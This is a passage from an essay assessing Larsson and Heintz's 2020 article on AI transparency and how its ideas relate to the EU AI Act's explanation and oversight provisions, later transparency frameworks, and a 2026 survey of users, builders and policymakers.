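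Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to what CK wanted. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, who must describe the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision (the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

In other ways Article 86 is narrow. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III and no others, and only decisions with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A contributor to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc therefore expects the GDPR to limit Article 86's practical impact. Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance, so Anna, the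 driver in the earlier example, could not use Article 86 to question her quote.

The delay also creates a problem with systems already on sale. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act generally applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. For Annex III systems, the rules start on 2 December 2027. Read literally, this exempts deployers of every such system now on sale, so Article 86 applies to almost nothing yet. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules. If it does not, a company could keep selling an unchanged hiring system after 2027 without applicants gaining the Article 86 right. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

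There is no evidence that Larsson and Heintz's article influenced any of these provisions. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC claims that it successfully called for Article 86. This is a campaign group's account of its own success, but it is a specific claim of influence. Heintz's work on the AI HLEG connects him to the policy that preceded the Act, but it does not show that lawmakers used the article.

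### More transparency for authorities than for individuals

Authorities have the most access to AI systems under the AI Act. Article 78 requires them, and others who apply the Act, to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain, but it does not allow companies to hide these from inspectors. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, can examine the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. They can also demand the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. This resembles de Laat's proposal to give full access only to oversight bodies.

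Kasia Söderlund, who wrote a doctoral thesis in Larsson's department at Lund University, found the same pattern in the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (Söderlund, 2025) compares what individuals and oversight bodies can learn about AI systems under each law. Individuals have some rights, but these are too limited to make AI lawful, ethical and robust. Authorities have much greater access, so Söderlund concludes that trustworthy AI depends mainly on them.

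This answers the question "transparent to whom?" more definitely than Larsson and Heintz did. It also suits the problems on their list that individuals cannot solve, such as discrimination hidden in personalised prices. Söderlund adds that legal powers are only a first step, and that authorities also need money, commitment to enforcement and independence from political and industry pressure.

The amendments of 2026, adopted a year after the thesis, moved further in this direction. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, became solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, enter their premises, question staff and appoint outside auditors. Companies that refuse to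 cooperate may face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. The power to appoint auditors partly provides for the algorithmic auditing that Larsson and Heintz mentioned, although the AI Office can choose whether to use it.

At the same time, the public will be able to see less. A provider that concludes a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, and so is not high-risk, must still enter it in an EU database but no longer has to summarise its reasons there. National authorities can ask for the full assessment. The European Union presents this as a better balance between accountability and paperwork, but journalists and researchers lose an easy way to spot dubious exemptions.

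Another amendment addresses the conflict between privacy and correcting bias, which Larsson and Heintz had taken from a draft of the AI HLEG guidelines. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Companies may use the data only if nothing else will work, must delete them afterwards and may not pass them on. The permission does not require the newly included companies to look for bias.

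It is uncertain whether national authorities can carry out their part. Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified the Commission of a single point of contact, while three more notifications awaited a final national decision. A country that has not notified the Commission may still have a working authority, but the low count suggests that many had fallen behind.

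CK's case only partly supports Söderlund's conclusion. She could not obtain an explanation alone and needed the data protection authority and the courts. But they became involved only because she complained, and the public body responsible for enforcing the Austrian ruling in her favour sided with the company. Effective oversight therefore depends on individuals who know enough to suspect that something is wrong and have a way to challenge oversight bodies that do too little. The EU judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling and sent the dispute, which concerned a €10 phone contract, back to Vienna.

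## How have the authors and others used the article since?

Larsson and Heintz reorganised the subject in two works published in 2023 with different co-authors. They kept the claim that transparency involves more than the model, but replaced their open-ended list of six aspects with shorter schemes.

### From six aspects to three levels and four facets

In *Three Levels of AI Transparency* (2023), Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz object that AI researchers often limit transparency to the algorithm. They distinguish algorithmic, interaction and social transparency, which broadly concern the AI system, its user and society. They argue that anyone who wants to build trust in AI has to consider all three.

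This scheme makes the terminology clearer, since "algorithmic transparency", the term that Larsson and Heintz had wanted to replace, now names only the narrowest level of AI transparency. But some of the six aspects don't fit into a single level, because the levels classify what people might want to know and these aspects are reasons why they can't find out. For example, a company may treat its model, its contract with a data broker or its figures on how different groups fare as trade secrets.

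*Four Facets of AI Transparency*, a handbook chapter by Larsson, Heintz and five colleagues, divides the subject into explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-offs. The seven work in departments ranging from computer science to laboratory medicine. The explanation facet covers the explainability research that the 2020 list of six aspects was meant to complement, so those aspects fall under the other three facets.

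| Aspect in the 2020 article | Place in the 2023 chapter |
|---|---|
| Ownership and trade secrets | Legal trade-off, in much more detail |
| Preventing abuse | Legal trade-off |
| User literacy | Literacy, now including auditors, lawmakers and developers |
| Symbols and metaphors | Mediation, now including charts, interfaces and consent notices |
| Markets in consumer data | No facet, only passing references |
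| Personalised outcomes | No facet, and almost no mention |

Mediation is how someone presents information about an AI system to an audience through words, images or interfaces. Larsson and colleagues adopt Ida Koivisto's idea that transparency is itself a medium and is never neutral. One of their examples is the cookie banner, which websites in the EU introduced to make data collection more transparent. Several studies suggest that most consumers don't understand these notices, and that people ignore them because there are so many.

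The new facet improves on "symbols and metaphors" because it separates finding an explanation from presenting it. A doctor may misread a chart of what influenced a prediction because the chart is badly designed, even if the calculation behind it is sound. Someone who tests only the calculation would miss the problem. Larsson and colleagues say little about how to test the presentation, and call mediation an understudied field whose findings are scattered across psychology, communication studies and interaction design.

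In the legal facet, Larsson and colleagues separate ownership and the risk of abuse from the rest of the original list and treat both as reasons for secrecy that the law weighs against openness. They also name some limits on secrecy. Trade secret law can oblige a company to disclose information in the public interest, and competition law prevents a dominant company from using secrets to abuse its position. Courts can also apply human rights law, as in a Dutch case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud.

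They are also more suspicious of secrecy than Larsson and Heintz were in 2020. They write that companies and governments can use legal protections to hide illegal conduct, including discrimination. Because they consider court cases slow and sometimes expensive, they look to authorities that inspect systems in confidence. But they doubt that these authorities will have the resources. The draft AI Act foresaw between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff per member state, which the legal scholar Michael Veale and a co-author called "dangerously optimistic".

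The chapter has no facet for two of the article's aspects, which is a real loss. It follows Burrell's three kinds of opacity fairly closely, and those two aspects went furthest beyond her categories. Larsson and colleagues mention "data ecologies" and call online advertising opaque, but they don't discuss data brokers or how hard it is to detect a pattern when each customer sees only one outcome.

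In the car insurance example, Anna would not discover that the broker may have confused her with a previous tenant, or that members of an ethnic minority pay more on average, even if she were better informed and had a clearer explanation and a better interface. An authority with full legal access might discover both, but only if it thought to look, which the 2020 list would have prompted it to do.

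### Second thoughts about literacy

In 2020 Larsson and Heintz treated literacy as a straightforward good, and Heintz had himself co-written a review of how schools introduce computational thinking.

Three years later Larsson and colleagues question two assumptions behind calls for AI literacy: that literacy necessarily empowers people, and that each individual is responsible for acquiring it. Nobody has settled whether literacy means being able to operate a system or to criticise it. A policy built on these assumptions relies on people to educate themselves, keep up with new uses of AI, understand the consequences and act. Meanwhile, the organisations that use the systems face less scrutiny, and accountability shifts towards "overwhelmed end-users".

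They support this with a comparison to online privacy, where people formally consent to data collection that they don't understand. They cite Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who argued in 2019 that companies cultivate resignation among consumers. The comparison is apt because privacy notices also gave individuals information and left them to protect themselves. But the chapter contains no example of an AI literacy programme that led a company or authority to do less.

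Larsson and colleagues ask who needs literacy rather than rejecting it. This points to a less troubling use, since training an inspector doesn't shift work onto the public.

More recent evidence from medicine fits the warning. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports an exercise in which people at a European university hospital sorted possible transparency measures by importance. The ability to request human review of an automated decision came first, with 84% calling it essential. For explaining the main factors, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence, the figure was 68% each. The researchers concluded that these needs had more to do with the stakes for patients than with technical familiarity, and that literacy training should not replace transparency built into the system. The exercise covered only one hospital and recorded what people wanted,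 without testing whether training would have served them just as well.

### What citing works take from the article

The research website Paperguide listed 386 citations of Larsson and Heintz's article in April 2026. That figure is only a rough guide because Paperguide doesn't name the index it comes from, and indexes cover different publications. By August 2026, Lund University had recorded 2,853 downloads of the article from its research portal. That total excludes people who read it on the journal's website.

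In later work, Larsson and colleagues cite the 2020 article three times, twice for the argument that transparency is a metaphor linked to seeing and openness, and once for the point that text and symbols in interfaces also convey explanations. They don't cite it for its list of six aspects or its charts of how often "transparency" occurs in research.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), a study of generative AI, cites the article for a definition of transparency as the degree to which the design, development and deployment of AI systems are visible and understandable to stakeholders. It also cites the article for the view that transparency includes how AI affects society. The definition is a paraphrase that doesn't appear in the article, but it fits Larsson and Heintz's focus on whole systems. It leaves out their account of the obstacles to transparency,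 which made the 2020 article more than a call for a broader view.

These two works are too few to represent the several hundred that cite the article, but they show that an author can cite it for its breadth or its account of metaphor without using its list.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

Smith and colleagues studied the question "transparent to whom?" by surveying 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on or advise on AI policy. Each rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used had them. The researchers also held a focus group with 20 users.

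Users, builders and policymakers all said that accuracy and privacy mattered most when they used AI tools. They also gave the 13 features similar average importance on a scale from 0 to 100, with 82 for users, 84 for builders and 83 for policymakers. But users thought fewer of the features were available. Among people who gave a definite answer, users said on average that 47% were available, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. Only 28% of users felt that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

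Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to builders' greater power over which features exist and what form they take. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that some of the missing transparency exists in places where users don't look or in language they don't follow. Larsson and Heintz would predict this from their aspects of literacy and symbols. Only 29% of users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's data, limitations and risks, while 73% of builders did. Similarly, 80% of builders but only 66% of users thought privacy information was available, although companies publish their privacy policies for everyone. The groups may also have had different tools in mind.

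The comparison between groups is more informative than the size of each gap. Smith and colleagues calculated each gap by subtracting the percentage of people who reported a feature from its importance score, but the two have no common unit. They also left out "I don't know" answers, although these are a sign of poor transparency: 121 of the 400 people could not say whether their tool had undergone an independent audit.

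The survey also tested whether people's priorities depend on the task. Participants chose the three most useful features for a simple, low-stakes question and then for a more serious case related to their role. Among users, the share who chose a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44% when the question concerned health. Builders choosing between models became more interested in matters such as audits and training data. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single transparency standard can serve everyone. But sources, plain explanations and confidence indicators remained popular in every case, which suggests that a common minimum with additions for particular uses would work quite well.

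Two findings are relevant to the choices made in 2020 and 2023. Users in the focus group wanted to know where their data went, who stored them and who would be accountable for their use. These questions belong to the aspect of data markets, which none of the authors' four facets covers. The survey also found that about a third of policymakers, but only 13–15% of users and builders, prioritised knowing whether AI was involved. Smith and colleagues therefore propose calling rules such as Article 50 of the AI Act "disclosure" laws, because the word "transparency" suggests that legislators have solved a larger problem. Larsson and Heintz had made a similar point about the word's flattering connotations.

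### Which questions must a system be able to answer?

Other researchers have tried to ask more precisely to whom AI should be transparent. The similarity of their work to the 2020 article is not by itself evidence that they drew on it, because Larsson and Heintz took the question from Kemper and Kolkman.

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines transparency as a relation between a system and a person with a particular role. A system is transparent to that person to the degree that its structure can settle their legitimate questions. To check this, the researchers map where information exists in a decision process, which steps transform it and which parts each role can see. They applied the method to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before introducing it.

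If such a tool gives the municipality only a total score for each applicant and keeps no record of how it arrived at the score, the municipality can't tell a rejected applicant whether a gap in her employment counted against her. Better writing wouldn't help, because the information no longer exists. The tool would have to keep a better record. If the supplier does keep the record but doesn't share it, the municipality needs a contract that gives it access.

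This is more precise than anything in the 2020 article, and it gives a buyer something to check before signing. It is more precise partly because Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the person can understand the answer, which Larsson and Heintz thought essential. They also have to say which questions are legitimate, much as Larsson and Heintz spoke of legitimate interests. They derive the questions from each role's rights, duties and practical responsibilities, so an applicant with few legal rights may have few legitimate questions.

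People in the same role may also disagree about what they need. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) concerns early adopters who build systems from several cooperating language models. Some wanted transparency to show non-technical users what a system can and cannot do, while others saw it mainly as a way for developers to find faults.

### What is transparency meant to achieve?

Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, do not cite Larsson and Heintz, but they criticise the wider approach that the article belongs to. They point out that people who call for AI transparency often don't say what it should accomplish. Some want accountability, so that someone can challenge and control the use of AI. Others want trust, in the hope that more people will accept AI. These aims can conflict, because a government may soften its transparency rules to widen adoption.

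The criticism applies to the 2020 article, whose conclusion names both trust and accountability as reasons transparency matters but doesn't consider that the two may conflict. It applies even more to the three levels, which Haresamudram and colleagues present as conditions for building trust. Transparency can rightly lower trust, as it did in the experiment with wolves and huskies.

Aula and Erkkilä also argue that the newer, sociotechnical idea of transparency draws attention away from democracy and markets, which the word was previously associated with. This criticism is less fair to Larsson and Heintz, who included ownership and the data trade. It applies better to the four facets, where the data trade has nearly disappeared.

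Their most serious objection, like Ananny and Crawford's, is that seeing a problem doesn't give anyone the means to correct it. They observe that governments trying to make algorithms transparent have mainly published descriptions of them. Amsterdam and Helsinki keep public registers, France expects public bodies to describe the algorithms they use in decisions, and the United Kingdom has a standard format for such descriptions. A resident can learn from a register that the city uses a system, but needs some other power to stop it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) defines transparency as meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and lets them act.

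The 2023 chapter partly answers the objection, because courts and inspectors can compel changes. But Aula and Erkkilä also want civil society to help control AI. That would require, for example, giving consumer organisations the right to demand data or bring a case, and Larsson and colleagues propose neither.
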